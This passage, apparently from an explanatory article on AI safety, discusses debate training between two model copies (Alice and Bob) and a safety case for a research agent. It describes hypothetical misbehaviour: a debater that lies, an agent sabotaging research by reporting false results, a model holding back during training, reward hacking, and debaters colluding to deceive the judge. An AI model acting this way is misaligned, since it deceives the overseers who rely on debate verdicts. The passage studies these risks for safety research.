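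This matters less for the Google DeepMind team's intended use. According to their post, they would keep only Alice's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. They accept that Bob may lie, and compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Bob's job is to make it hard for Alice to earn rewards with wrong answers. An AI system that often earns rewards by getting round what its users wanted may learn to do so more generally, and the team hopes that more accurate rewards will prevent this.

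However, the same model plays Alice and Bob, so training rewards it both for solving problems correctly and for persuading a judge that correct solutions are wrong. The experiment measured how often its solutions were right, but not whether practice as Bob made it more willing to mislead people elsewhere.

### From correct verdicts to a safe system

Buhl and colleagues describe what else a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained by debate. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back something like a research paper after about 12 hours, and starts afresh each time.

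The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Its error rate stays low while the company is using it.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim needs evidence that the system has not been avoiding successful strategies so that training wouldn't reinforce them. Kenton and colleagues compared versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training and found little further improvement late in training. That suggests training had settled, but it could also settle while a model was holding back. Buhl and colleagues propose training Bob further while Alice stays fixed. If her reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that she was already facing the strongest criticism Bob could find. They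 say nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind.

For the second claim, a developer has to show that the debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every argument and counterargument, and that those answers are usually true. The protocol therefore has to deal with obfuscated arguments, and the judges must not share too many errors. The results of Kenton and colleagues support part of this claim, since a critic kept the judge's rewards more accurate. But they tested competition mathematics, where each problem has a definite answer, while the research questions in the safety case often have no definite answer.

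Buhl and colleagues support the third claim by proposing to keep training the system while it is in use. Debates would cover its actions as well as its answers, and it would receive the same kinds of rewards as before. A system that behaved well only during its original training would then have less opportunity to change afterwards.

The fourth claim depends on how much damage a single error can do. If the agent takes 10,000 actions before a reset and one in a thousand is bad, the company should expect about ten bad actions. That error rate would be good protection if sabotaging a paper without detection took fifty bad actions, but it would be far too high if sabotage took only one. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error could be as harmful as possible, because a hostile system might save its errors for when they matter most. Their argument therefore doesn't cover settings where a few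 mistakes could be disastrous.

In this safety case, "honesty" means giving correct answers, which a developer can try to measure. This differs from the ordinary meaning, since a system that sincerely reports a mistaken belief counts as dishonest, while one that doesn't care about the truth counts as honest if it answers correctly in order to win debates. Even perfect verdicts would not show a developer whether a system wanted to tell the truth or only to win. The difference could matter as soon as lying became the better way to win or the debates stopped. Holland and colleagues add that even when a debater is honest and the verdicts are correct, it may also be pursuing other, unwanted aims.

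Buhl and colleagues say their argument is not very strong with current techniques, and they present it mainly as a guide to the problems researchers still need to solve. The argument also depends on the two debaters really opposing each other. If both already wanted to deceive the judge, they could cooperate, with Bob raising only objections that Alice could easily answer. The Google DeepMind team therefore proposes to begin debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude. A developer would need evidence from outside the debates that the model had not reached that point, because a judge watching two colluding debaters might see only a good answer survive weak criticism.
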